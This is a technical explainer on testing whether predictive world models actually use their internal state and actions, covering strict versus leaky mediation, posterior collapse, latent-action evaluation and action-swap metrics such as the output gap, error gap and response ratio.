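# Testing whether a predictive model uses its internal state by comparing alternative actions

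## Predictive models, hidden states and what it means to condition on a state

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. For example, it might predict the next camera image of a table from the current image and a command to a robot arm, or the next phone screen from the current screen and a tap. The term has no settled meaning beyond that. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that several branches of AI build systems under this name without agreeing on what such a system should predict. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines a world model by its function, as a system that holds some summary of the world beyond the current observation. The summary must evolve in a way that constrains what comes next, and it must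 reflect the consequences of actions.

One step of such a model is a function of three inputs:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = g(o_t, z_t, a_t)$$

The observation $o_t$ is what the model receives at the current moment, such as an image, a screen or text, and $a_t$ is the action. The history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$ contains all observations and actions up to now, and the internal state $z_t$ is whatever the model carries forward from it. The prediction $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ may be an image, a piece of text or a vector that encodes the next observation. Many models omit $z_t$. For example, most models that predict phone and computer screens take only the current screen and the action, according to *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026).

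People build world models largely to choose actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a planner proposes many action sequences, the model predicts where each one leads, and the planner refines the sequences whose predicted end is closest to the goal. The planner then executes the first few actions and plans again. This procedure depends on differences between predictions, because a model that predicted the same future for every action, however realistic, would give every sequence the same score.

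### Why one observation is often not enough

Suppose someone moves a file into the Documents folder on a phone and goes back to the home screen. The home screen looks the same as before, but opening Documents will now show the file. *The GUI Is Not the State* uses a moved file as its leading example. A model that receives only the current screen and the tap may predict the folder without the file, because the home screen does not show that the file was moved. An agent that is unsure can open the folder and look, but the world model has to predict from the inputs it has.

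This is partial observability. The environment's true state $s_t$ and the action together determine what happens next, or the odds of what happens next, but the observation $o_t$ reveals only part of that state. The environment's hidden state consists of the facts that affect the outcome and are missing from $o_t$. Engineers also call the vector inside a recurrent network its "hidden state", but here the term always refers to facts about the phone or the room. The internal state $z_t$ is something inside the model.

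The same difficulty arises in physical settings. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, test models in a maze whose corridors look alike, and on a tabletop where a push can leave the visible pixels unchanged but still determine whether a hidden object comes within reach several steps later. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) points out that a single image may hide velocity even when every object is in view, so a photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling. State aliasing occurs when two situations look identical but some action leads to different outcomes in them.

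The history can supply the missing fact if something in it revealed that fact. For robot video prediction, *FutureWorlds* (2026) compares a model that keeps only the latest frame with versions that keep more, up to the first frame and the six most recent ones. All versions use the same actions and image encoding. Recent history improves the predicted video on every dataset, but these results are average image-quality scores, which don't show whether the extra frames supplied hidden facts or just made the motion smoother.

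### The forms an internal state takes

A history grows without limit, so most designs compress it or select from it. The ideal is a state that loses nothing relevant. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, call this predictive sufficiency and define it by the condition

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) \quad \text{for all } h_t, a_t$$

The condition means that, given the state and the action, the rest of the history does not help predict the next observation. It covers only one step, so a state can satisfy it and still lack a fact that matters three steps later.

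The most common form of hidden state is a recurrent vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that the model updates at every step using the vector's old value, the last action and the new observation. Zhou and Zhang's model works this way. When it predicts several steps ahead, it has no new observations, so it uses its own predicted encoding in the update instead. A recurrent vector is compact, but people can't tell what it represents by looking at the numbers.

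A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden facts, $b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t)$, such as a 90% chance that the file is in Documents. Kim restates the standard result that an exact belief, together with known rules for how the environment changes, produces observations and gives rewards, is enough to predict future observations and work out the best actions. Real environments have far too many possible states to list, and recurrent vectors are in effect learned approximations to the exact belief.

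Other systems store past experience largely unprocessed. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) keeps a memory bank of up to 100 records, each holding an observation, the action taken and the observation that followed. The system measures the word overlap between a candidate action and every stored action (shared words divided by all words in either), then copies up to five of the best-matching records into the language model's prompt. A second bank holds up to 128 short rules, which the language model extracts from its own failed predictions. Retrieval complicates any test that swaps actions, because a different action retrieves different records even though the bank is unchanged. The prediction may therefore change because of the new records as well as the new action.

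A state can also be a written record. Gao and colleagues have a language model turn the history into a list of facts in a fixed machine-readable format, where each fact is a relation and the things it relates. The same model then predicts the next list from the current list and the action, and predicts the next observation from the predicted list. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) does something similar for text adventure games, with a written state that covers the player's location, the connections between rooms, the condition of objects, the inventory and progress towards sub-goals. Researchers can check a written state against the simulator's true state fact by fact.

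Whatever its form, stored information still has to reach the prediction. Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, combined three ways of storing the past with five ways of feeding it into the predictor, and measured the error of ten-step imagined sequences in a two-room maze. With no added memory, the error in encoded space was 1.37. Placing a store of past frame encodings in front of the predictor's ordinary input cut the error to 0.80. Feeding in the same kind of store by rescaling the signals inside each layer gave an error of 1.57, worse than with no memory. *Echo-Memory* (2026) reports a related failure in video models: some stored a compact record of a scene that the generator could not use when the camera returned. It recommends evaluating storage and read-out separately.

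### How a JEPA is trained

Several of the experiments in later sections use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model that predicts the encoded form of a future observation instead of the observation itself. The version in Subramanian (2026), *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, has three parts. An encoder turns the current observation into a vector. A predictor takes that vector and the action and outputs a guess at the next vector. A target encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first encoder, turns the real next observation into the vector that the guess should match:

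$$e_t = f(o_t), \qquad \hat{e}_{t+1} = q(e_t, a_t), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert \hat{e}_{t+1} - \bar{f}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the encoder $f$ and the predictor $q$ to reduce the error, and treats the output of the target encoder $\bar{f}$ as fixed. After each step, the target encoder's weights move slightly towards the encoder's. In Subramanian's model, each new target weight is 99.6% of its old value plus 0.4% of the corresponding encoder weight.

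The slow copy is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, making prediction trivially perfect but the vectors useless. Subramanian also penalises vectors that vary too little or whose components duplicate each other. Maes and colleagues drop the slow copy and rely on a single penalty that pushes the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution.

A model may be given actions only late in training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without actions, by hiding patches of each clip and predicting their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video with actions.

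Not every JEPA has an internal state. Subramanian's predictor receives $e_t$, the encoding of a single observation, and no information from earlier steps. Other JEPAs carry information forward. The robot predictor in V-JEPA 2 attends to earlier frames and actions, and *MA-JEPA* (2026), a system for several agents acting together, passes its predicted encodings to a separate component that builds a state from them.

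### What conditioning means

Engineers often call a model "action-conditioned" when it has a socket for the action. The definition here asks for more. A prediction conditions on an input if changing that input, with the others held fixed, changes the prediction. For the internal state, this means that there are an observation $o$, an action $a$ and two states $z$ and $z'$ such that

$$g(o, z, a) \neq g(o, z', a)$$

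and for the action, that there are two actions $a$ and $a'$ with $g(o, z, a) \neq g(o, z, a')$. A network whose weights on the action input are all zero accepts an action at every step and conditions on none of them. Less extreme cases turn up in real models, and Subramanian lists connected action inputs with little effect among the things that confuse evaluation.

"Changing" an input means that the experimenter sets it, rather than comparing two recorded episodes that happen to differ in it. Drivers brake at red lights, so a model whose predictions depend on the lights but not the brake will still predict differently for episodes with braking than for those without. If the model samples its output at random, two runs with identical inputs can differ, so the experimenter has to compare whole distributions or samples drawn with the same random numbers.

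In this literature, a "counterfactual action" is usually an alternative action supplied from the same situation. This is weaker than a strict causal counterfactual, which must also account for what was observed in the recorded episode, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026).

### Present, used, used correctly

Three claims about a state are easily confused: that it contains some piece of information, that the prediction depends on that information, and that the prediction depends on it in the right way. In the phone example, suppose three models start from the same home screen and each has a correct record of where the file is.

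| State records the file as | Action | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in Documents | open Documents | file listed | no file | no file | file listed |
| elsewhere | open Documents | no file | no file | file listed | no file |
| in Documents | open Clock | clock | clock | clock | clock |

All three models contain the information, but Model A never uses it, Model B uses it backwards, and only Model C uses it correctly. Each model makes a different prediction for opening the clock than for opening the folder, so a test that changed only the action could find a difference in all three.

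To test whether a model's internal state contains a fact, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to read the fact out of that state. A successful probe is little evidence that the model uses the fact. On one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the language model answered wrongly. A model can also use signals that probes read poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that replacing certain middle-layer signals flips the answer, although probes recover little from them. It also finds late-layer signals from which a probe reads the count accurately, but replacing those no longer affects the answer. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces the general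 point to Elazar and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a probe's accuracy is no evidence either way about use. They instead removed the information to see whether behaviour changed.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of a model whose state exactly determines a label that never affects its answer. The label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model scores the two possible answers as 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer. Its scores still depend on $Z$, so any claim that a model conditions on its state has to specify which output it concerns.

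A model can use its state correctly and still make a false prediction, because the state may be wrong. If the file is in Documents but the state records it elsewhere, a model that predicts an empty folder is wrong even though it read its state correctly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the system use a representation's information for its task and that the representation be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the second requirement as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation. Harding's version is more practical for testing world models, because a wrong record and a misreading of a correct record need different repairs.

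*The GUI Is Not the State* gives the arithmetic. Let $U$ be whatever the model receives besides the observation and the action, such as a written state computed from the history. Measure error by log loss, the penalty for giving low probability to what then happens. The model's average loss exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the full history by exactly

$$I(h_t;\, o_{t+1} \mid o_t, U, a_t) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, U, a_t) \,\Vert\, q_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, U, a_t)\big)$$

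The first term is the information about the next observation that the history contains and the model's inputs lack. Only better inputs can remove it. The second term is the distance between the model's prediction $q_\theta$ and the best prediction possible from its inputs. Models A and B have inputs that lack nothing relevant from the history, so all of their error is in the second term, which does not distinguish ignoring the state from reading it backwards.

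## Why accurate prediction does not show that the state is used

Models A and B in the file example made wrong predictions, so checking their accuracy would have exposed the problem. A model that predicts correctly is harder to judge, because it may get the missing fact from somewhere other than its state. Suppose a phone model receives a written record of where each file is and a full log of past screens and taps. It can predict what Documents contains by finding the move in the log. Blanking out the record would then leave its predictions unchanged.

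The log is a bypass, meaning that information can go through it to the prediction without passing through the internal state. Gao and colleagues argue that when the current observation lacks a fact the prediction needs, the model has to get it from the history. If the state is the only route from the history to the prediction, an accurate model must have put the fact in its state. But if another route is open, the fact may have come that way, so accuracy is not evidence about the state. They call closing every other route strict mediation.

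### Three designs

The argument compares three ways of building a model, which differ only in what the predictor receives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no state:}\quad & \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t) \\
\text{leaky:}\quad & z_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t, h_t, a_t) \\
\text{strict:}\quad & z_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad \hat{z}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t), \quad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{z}_{t+1}, a_t)
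\end{aligned}
$$

The no-state model reads the whole history every time and never writes a summary. The leaky model writes a summary, then reads the history again. In the strict model, only the first step has access to the history. Strict and leaky models are both in use. Gao and colleagues class the first three versions of Dreamer, a family of world models for training agents, as strict, and Dreamer 4 as leaky because it reads the full sequence of past encodings.

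### The two propositions

By Proposition 2, a leaky model can predict optimally while its state contains no information about the history. The proof uses a model that writes the same string $c$ after every history. Its predictor receives $h_t$ and $a_t$, so it can ignore $c$ and output the true probabilities $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, which are optimal predictions. The state $z_t$ is always $c$, so $I(z_t; h_t) = 0$. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not whether training would produce one.

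The same trick fails in the strict design because a predictor that receives only $c$ and the action makes the same prediction for opening Documents wherever the file is.

Proposition 1 generalises this failure. If a strict model predicts optimally for every history and action, its state is sufficient for the next observation. The proof is short when the state is a fixed function of the history, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. If two histories $h$ and $h'$ produce the same state, the predictor receives identical inputs for any given action, so it makes the same prediction after both. Both predictions are correct by assumption, so the true odds after $h$ and $h'$ must be equal. Once the state is known, the rest of the history therefore adds no information about the next observation.

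Gao and colleagues state the result for states that the model samples at random, but in that case it needs a further condition. Suppose it rains with probability 80% after one history and 20% after another. A model writes "rain" in its state 80% of the time after the first history and 20% after the second, then predicts whatever it wrote. Averaged over its randomness, the model gives the right odds. But its state is not sufficient, because someone who reads "rain" would still forecast better if they knew which history had occurred. The result holds if the state is deterministic, as it is in their evaluations, or if the score applies to each sampled state separately.

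Real models are not optimal, so the paper also proves an approximate version, which uses the separate scoring. If the model's average log loss exceeds the best achievable from the history by $\epsilon$, then the history contains at most $\epsilon$ more information about the next observation than the state does. This follows because the excess loss is the sum of missing information and misreading, as shown at the end of the previous section. Neither can be negative, so the missing information cannot exceed the whole excess loss. Using the bound requires knowing the best achievable loss, which people rarely know outside a simulator.

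### What happened in the text games

Gao and colleagues tested the designs in TextWorld, which generates text adventures about cooking, and ScienceWorld, a text environment of science tasks. They recorded 2,726 episodes in TextWorld and 600 in ScienceWorld, from players ranging from expert to random. For the final evaluation, they held out 439 TextWorld episodes and 60 ScienceWorld episodes. The world models were language models with 0.5, 4 and 32 billion parameters.

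The strict model learns by trial and error because gradients can't flow through a written state. For each history, it samples four states, four next states from each of those, and four observations from each next state. A state's reward is the average reward of the observations that descend from it.

They report two F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that are predicted. The observation score compares the facts in the predicted text with those in the real text. The state score compares the written state with the facts that the game engine needs to write the next observation.

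On TextWorld, the one-step observation scores of the leaky and strict models differ by less than 0.04 at every model size and difficulty. The strict model's state score is always higher, by 5% to 30%, and its advantage grows with the number of facts the next observation requires. At the largest model size, when the next observation requires at least four facts, the leaky model scores 0.693 on observations and 0.425 on states, while the strict model scores 0.706 and 0.531. This is a mild form of the pattern expected from the argument, since the leaky model's state, with a score of 0.425, is far from the empty one in Proposition 2.

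The largest one-step gain in state score, 57%, is weaker evidence because it comes from hard ScienceWorld cases in which the leaky model also predicted observations poorly. Its observation score was 0.356, compared with 0.728 for the strict model, so these cases don't show that a model can predict accurately despite a poor state.

The designs separate further when the model has to predict several steps ahead without new observations. These are the scores for the 4-billion-parameter model:

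| | TextWorld, 1 step | TextWorld, 9 steps | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation score, no state | 0.728 | 0.505 | 0.793 | 0.654 |
| Observation score, leaky | 0.693 | 0.433 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| Observation score, strict | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| State score, leaky | 0.290 | 0.106 | 0.502 | 0.218 |
| State score, strict | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.536 | 0.418 |

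Their explanation is that a leaky model learns to rely on the true history, and in a long rollout it has to make do with a history partly made of its own predictions. Every earlier mistake stays in the input. A strict model passes forward only its state. If each update shrinks the difference between two states by a factor $L < 1$ and adds at most $\eta$ of new error, an initial state error $e_0$ becomes at most

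$$L^m e_0 + \eta\,\frac{1 - L^m}{1 - L}$$

after $m$ steps, which never exceeds a fixed limit. But $L < 1$ is a property of the dynamics that the model happens to learn, and closing the bypass does not guarantee it.

The training rewards also strongly affect prediction scores. With a reward for accurate observations alone, the strict 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.408 on TextWorld observations after nine steps, slightly below the leaky model's 0.433. Its score reached 0.541 only after training also required a valid format and rewarded states that contain the facts in the predicted observation. Two further rewards for compactness raised it to 0.570. The bypass was closed throughout, so strict mediation alone does not explain the better rollouts. The two models also differ in more than the bypass, because the leaky model writes its state, next state and observation in a single response,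 while the strict model uses three separate prompts.

Strict mediation can also reduce accuracy, because the model cannot recover anything that the summary misses. A strict version that used vectors instead of text scored 0.547 on the hardest TextWorld observations with the largest model, compared with 0.655 for the model with no state.

### What a strict model can still get away with

Proposition 1 guarantees only that the state is sufficient to predict the next observation. If the current observation already determines the next one, a state that just copies the current observation meets this condition. Closing the bypass forces information through the state, but that information need not include anything from the past.

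In the worked example in Gao and colleagues, the player walks from a bathroom into a corridor and then types "look". The leaky model's state still places the player in the bathroom, and it predicts the bathroom again. The strict model correctly predicts a corridor, although its state also lists a fried cookbook. This correct prediction does not show that the strict model used its state, because the true next observation repeats the current one and a model with no memory could have got it right.

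A model can score well on average even if it only guesses at the steps that need memory. Suppose the current observation determines the correct prediction at 95% of steps, and the other 5% depend on a hidden fact with two equally likely values. A model that uses only the current observation and guesses the hidden fact is right 97.5% of the time. Proposition 1 avoids this problem because it requires optimal prediction after every history and for every action, but no experiment meets that standard, and recorded data usually show only one action from each situation.

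The state score has a similar limitation because it counts only the facts needed for the next observation. If the player is about to open the clock, a correct record of the moved file lowers the score. The strict model can also predict every next observation accurately without keeping the file's location in its state, because it rereads the full history whenever it receives a new observation. It can leave the location out now and recover it just before someone opens the folder. Long rollouts are a better test because the model cannot reread the history during them.

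A more direct check is whether older information still improves the prediction. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) proposes fitting a helper model to the main model's errors, first from the current state alone and then with earlier states added. If the helper improves the prediction using the current state alone, the main model is not making full use of that state. If adding earlier states improves the prediction further on held-out data, this suggests that the current state has lost predictive information, provided the first helper was flexible enough to extract all such information from the current state.

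For a JEPA, accurate prediction can show even less, because the model also learns the target it is trying to predict. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), researchers removed the penalty that keeps LeWorldModel's encodings spread out. The error of its predicted encodings fell by a factor of more than 10,000, to about 0.000002, but planning success on four tasks also fell, from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, but the drops are large.

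Some designers add a bypass deliberately. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) gives an earlier frame to the decoder, which turns encodings back into images. This reduces reconstruction error by 17 to 25%, because the encoding only has to carry what the earlier frame does not show. Such a bypass is harmless for facts that never change, but it makes image quality a poor guide to what the encoding contains.

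### Posterior collapse

Researchers met this problem a decade earlier in variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE's encoder turns an input $x$, such as a sentence, into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over vectors. A decoder then reconstructs $x$ from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

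The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second penalizes the model for letting $z$ depend on the input, by measuring how much $q(z \mid x)$ differs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$. In posterior collapse, $q(z \mid x)$ equals $p(z)$ for every input, so the penalty is zero and $z$ contains no information about $x$.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that the model learned to ignore $z$ in nearly all their straightforward training runs. Their decoder predicted each word from $z$ and the preceding words, and the preceding words were enough to predict well. Introducing the KL penalty for using $z$ gradually helped, as did hiding preceding words from the decoder. On a standard collection of news text, an ordinary language model had a loss of 100 and the VAE had a loss of 101, of which the KL penalty made up only 2. When they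 hid all the preceding words, the VAE used $z$ and the penalty rose to 15, but its total loss rose to 125. A language model with the same restriction had a loss of 135. *Variational Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) later called this way of getting around $z$ the "bypassing phenomenon", after finding that a model with a direct connection from encoder to decoder could generate only very similar sentences.

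*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny et al., 2019) attributes collapse to the encoder lagging behind the decoder early in training, so that the decoder learns to ignore $z$ before $z$ is informative. The paper's remedy is to update the encoder many times for each decoder update until $z$ stops gaining information about the input. On a set of Yahoo texts, the ordinary VAE had a loss of 329.0 and a KL term of 0.0, while the VAE trained with the remedy had a loss of 328.2 and a KL term of 5.6. A language model with no $z$ had a loss of 328.0. These losses are too similar to show which of the three models used a latent vector.

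Later work has looked for the exact conditions under which posterior collapse occurs. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold. Collapse begins when the noise variance assumed by the decoder exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is roughly the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) argues that collapse can have two separate causes. The reconstruction signal can fade faster than the penalty for encoding information in $z$, or sampling noise can drown out what the encoder computed. Demisse also measured how strongly the decoder's output responds to small changes in $z$. Two image models with almost the same predictive score, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, differed in this response by a factor of 6.2.

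Collapse still happens in current world models. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) describes a robot video model that receives the first frame and a vector representing the movement. Early in training, its videos showed the arm reaching for a cup whether the vector came from a clip with movement or a still one, because the first frame alone suggested the reach.

The comparison with VAEs is limited because a VAE's training loss explicitly penalizes using $z$, whereas a leaky world model's loss may not penalize using its state. Training is therefore less likely to make the leaky model stop using its state entirely, which fits the middling state scores of the leaky models in the text games.

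### Why a gain from adding a latent is also weak evidence

Another approach is to add a state vector and see whether prediction improves, as it did when Laird and Clark placed a memory in front of their maze model's input. An improvement is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it doesn't show what the vector contributed. Prediction may improve because the extra inputs give the predictor more capacity, or because the vector carries simple information such as how much time has passed.

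Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, study this problem for latent actions. Most video comes without a record of actions, so some models infer a vector from consecutive frames and treat it as the action between them. To test whether such a vector carries information about the action, Zhou and colleagues train three separate predictors of the same type on the same data. Here "state" means the robot's measured physical state, not a model's internal state:

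- The state route receives only the robot's current state.
- The latent route receives the current state and the inferred vector.
- The control route receives the current state and a variable that is not an action, either progress through the episode or the episode's identity, whichever predicts better on validation data.

Each predictor estimates the recorded action and, separately, the change in the robot's physical state. The Latent Action Support Ratio, or LASR, compares their errors on held-out episodes:

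$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{latent}}}{\min\{E_{\text{state}},\, E_{\text{control}}\}}$$

A value below 1 means that the latent vector beats both alternatives. The researchers tested five published models on 2,048 transitions from 49 robot demonstrations. The models' geometric means over two targets and five data splits ranged from 0.750 to 1.095, and two were above 1. When the researchers supplied the recorded action as the latent, its worst score was 0.174, so the test can detect action information when it is there.

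The control changes many of the conclusions. In one set of 50 comparisons, the latent vector improved on the current state alone in 20, but the non-action control did at least as well in 8 of those. In a separate test with deliberately corrupted actions, 35 of 36 comparisons showed an improvement over the current state, but 16 of the 36 failed against a control. Anyone who looked only at the improvements would have concluded that all of these vectors contained information about the action.

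LASR also has a serious gap, because a vector computed from the next frame can contain the outcome instead of the action. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately supplied features of the next frame, those features passed all ten comparisons. They also kept the action fixed while changing an object's final position, and all 320 latent vectors changed. Across the five models, better scores went with more accurate actions when a simulator executed the decoded action for one step. For a complete robot policy, however, they found no clear relation between the score and success.

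The same comparison would work for an internal state, with a step counter or the memory from a different episode as the control. It would still measure only how much the state helps a newly trained predictor, and a probe has the same limit. In the phone example, an accurate record of the files would pass this test even if the world model took every answer from the log.

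## Swapping the action: how the gap is defined and measured

An action swap tests the finished model directly, whereas LASR and probes both require training a new predictor. The experimenter gives the model the same situation twice, once with the action actually taken and once with a different one, and compares the two predictions.

Let $a$ be the recorded action and $a'$ the alternative. The predictions are $p = g(o, z, a)$ and $p' = g(o, z, a')$, with the same observation and internal state in both. Let $y$ be the outcome that followed $a$, and $y'$ the outcome that would have followed $a'$. For a JEPA, these are the target encoder's vectors for the two next observations. Researchers use three measures:

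$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{output gap} &= \lVert p - p' \rVert^2 \\
\text{error gap} &= \lVert p' - y \rVert^2 - \lVert p - y \rVert^2 \\
\text{response ratio} &= \frac{\lVert p - p' \rVert^2}{\lVert y - y' \rVert^2}
\end{aligned}
$$

The output gap is the distance between the model's predictions under the two actions, and computing it doesn't require knowing what happened. The error gap is how much worse the model predicts the recorded future when given the other action. The response ratio compares the output gap with the true gap between the two outcomes, so it also requires $y'$, the outcome of the other action. Recorded data rarely contain $y'$, so experimenters usually get it by forking a simulator, which means copying its full state and executing one action from each copy, as Subramanian did with a simulated soft object.

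Papers use different names and distances for these measures. *Genie* (2024), a video model that infers actions from footage, has an early error gap, which is the drop in an image-quality score when random actions replace the inferred ones. *DashVMC* (2026), a model of the game Geometry Dash, uses the difference in log loss. *Magic-W0* (2026), a robot model, reports both the change in output and the change in loss. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines an "action sensitivity ratio" as the fraction of action changes that detectably change the outcome, which is different from the response ratio above.

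### A worked example

Suppose the recorded action moves a ball to +1 and the alternative moves it to −1, and a model predicts +0.1 and −0.1. The output gap is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the true gap is $2^2 = 4$, so the response ratio is 0.01, close to the 0 expected of a model that ignores its action. However, the model's squared error against the recorded outcome is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ with the recorded action and $1.1^2 = 1.21$ with the alternative, so the error gap is 0.40, a rise of 49%.

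Part of the discrepancy arises because the response ratio uses a squared distance. The two predictions are a tenth as far apart as they should be, so the ratio is a hundredth. More generally, a model that predicts $+c$ and $-c$ has a response ratio of $c^2$ and an error gap of $4c$, so as the response weakens, the ratio shrinks much faster than the error gap.

The rest comes from where the predictions lie relative to the truth. Expanding the squares gives

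$$\text{error gap} = \text{output gap} + 2\,(p' - p)\cdot(p - y)$$

In the example, the output gap contributes 0.04 and the second term contributes 0.36. The second term is zero when the model predicts the recorded future perfectly. Otherwise it depends on the direction in which the prediction moves, and it can be negative. Here are five models of the same ball:

| Predictions for $a$ and $a'$ | Output gap | Response ratio | Error gap |
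|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.40 |
| +2 and 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The output gap and response ratio don't distinguish a weak response in the right direction from an equally weak one in the wrong direction. The error gap does, but it is zero for the model that predicts +2 and 0, even though those predictions differ by exactly the right amount. Both predictions are 1 too high, so the recorded outcome of +1 lies halfway between them and the error is the same under either action.

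With a fork, the experimenter can compute an error gap against each true outcome and add the two gaps. The sum is $2\,(p - p')\cdot(y - y')$. Adding the same offset to both predictions doesn't change it. The sum is 0.8 for the weak model, −0.8 for the reversed model, and 8 for both the offset model and the perfect model.

### Which action to swap in

The size of any gap depends on the alternative, and each common choice has its own confound.

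A shuffled action comes from another episode. Subramanian takes the action from the same time step and corrects the shuffle wherever an episode would receive its own action. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of actions realistic, but an action may not suit its new situation. For example, a tap from one phone screen may hit an empty part of another, where the correct prediction is that nothing happens.

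The current observation can also reveal the recorded action. Subramanian's simulator holds each command for three observations, so the object's velocity may already reflect the command when the swap occurs. The model could then continue the visible motion without using the action it receives. Subramanian therefore reports separate results for swaps made when the command changes and for all other swaps.

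The gap also depends on which clip the donor actions come from. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports that swapping in actions from another clip raised pixel error by 98 to 102% in one experiment on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, with donor clips from the same task, the rise was only 21 to 26%. The models may use actions less on unfamiliar data, but actions from the same task may also be more alike, and the same increase in error is a smaller percentage when the starting error is larger.

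A zero action is not always neutral, because its meaning depends on how the system encodes actions. In a video game it means pressing nothing, which may be what the player was doing anyway. For a robot that takes absolute joint angles, a row of zeros is a command to move to a particular pose. An average action may not be neutral either. Subramanian's mean action is zero after normalisation, but it does not command zero force. The average of steering left and steering right is driving straight on, which may never occur at a junction.

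An opposite action usually makes the true outcomes differ more, which helps detection. But if nobody would take that action in that situation, the error can rise because the input is unlike the model's training data.

Using a fixed set of alternative actions keeps the comparison the same in every situation. *AnyGoal* (2026) does this with models trained on expert behaviour and finds lower sensitivity where the expert's behaviour is constrained. In those situations, the training data contain few examples of what other actions do. Geometry Dash has only one button, which leaves little choice of alternative, so *DashVMC* flips the button input.

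*UWM-JEPA* (2026) shows how much the error gap depends on the choice of alternative, even within one model. The model predicts the sign of an object's velocity after a sequence of actions. Its accuracy was 77.0% with the correct actions, 73.3% with no actions, 68.5% with shuffled actions and about 64% with wrong ones, so the gap is 3.7, 8.5 or about 13 percentage points. A researcher who reports only one of these gaps should say which alternative produced it.

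### Putting the gap on a scale

Raw gaps in encoded space have no common unit. Multiplying all of a model's encodings by ten multiplies its output gap by a hundred without changing how it uses actions. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested models on 256 episodes per task with correct and opposite actions. In a block-pushing task, the opposite action raised LeWorldModel's error by 0.3834 and DINO-WM's by 0.00364. These increases don't show which model uses actions more, even though the first is about a hundred times larger, because each model's error is calculated in its own encoding.

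To remove differences in overall scale, Subramanian divides the output gap by the average variance of the model's predictions, and the true gap by the average variance of the target encodings. Two models may still encode different things, however. Another remedy is to compare the action with a different change to the same model's input or target. Hristov and colleagues changed the colours in the target image by an amount that matched the action's effect on the pixels. For DINO-WM, the colour change raised the error by 0.0498 on average, compared with 0.0031 for a wrong action. The model uses the action, but colour affects its error much more.

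Dividing by the size of the action change, as *Agentic World Modeling* suggests for outcomes, corrects for how much the action changed, not for how much that change affects the environment. Moving a tap by a few pixels can open a different app, while doubling the force on a wall does nothing. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) similarly proposes auditing models by measuring how their predictions respond to perturbations of the action. Judging whether a model's response is correct also requires knowing how strongly the environment responds.

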